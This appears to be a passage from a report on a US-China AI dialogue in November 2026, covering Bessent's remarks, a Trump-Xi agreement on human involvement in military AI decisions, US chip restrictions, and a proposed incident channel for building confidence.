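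Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the US side of the AI dialogue with China. On November 10 he said he expected the countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release," according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to advance the dialogue during Trump's visit to Shenzhen.

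Trump and Xi Jinping met there on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement included the agreement. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. Neither KJZZ nor Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentions a separate November session of the dialogue.

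Three days before Xi met Trump, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to American chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Xi still told Trump at the meeting that AI must always remain under human control.

An incident channel and shared testing methods resemble the first stage that Scher and colleagues propose, in which governments build confidence through openness before they accept limits. The channel could be useful even without a treaty, since a quick warning might keep a government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. But the terms announced so far don't include training limits, chip counts or inspections.
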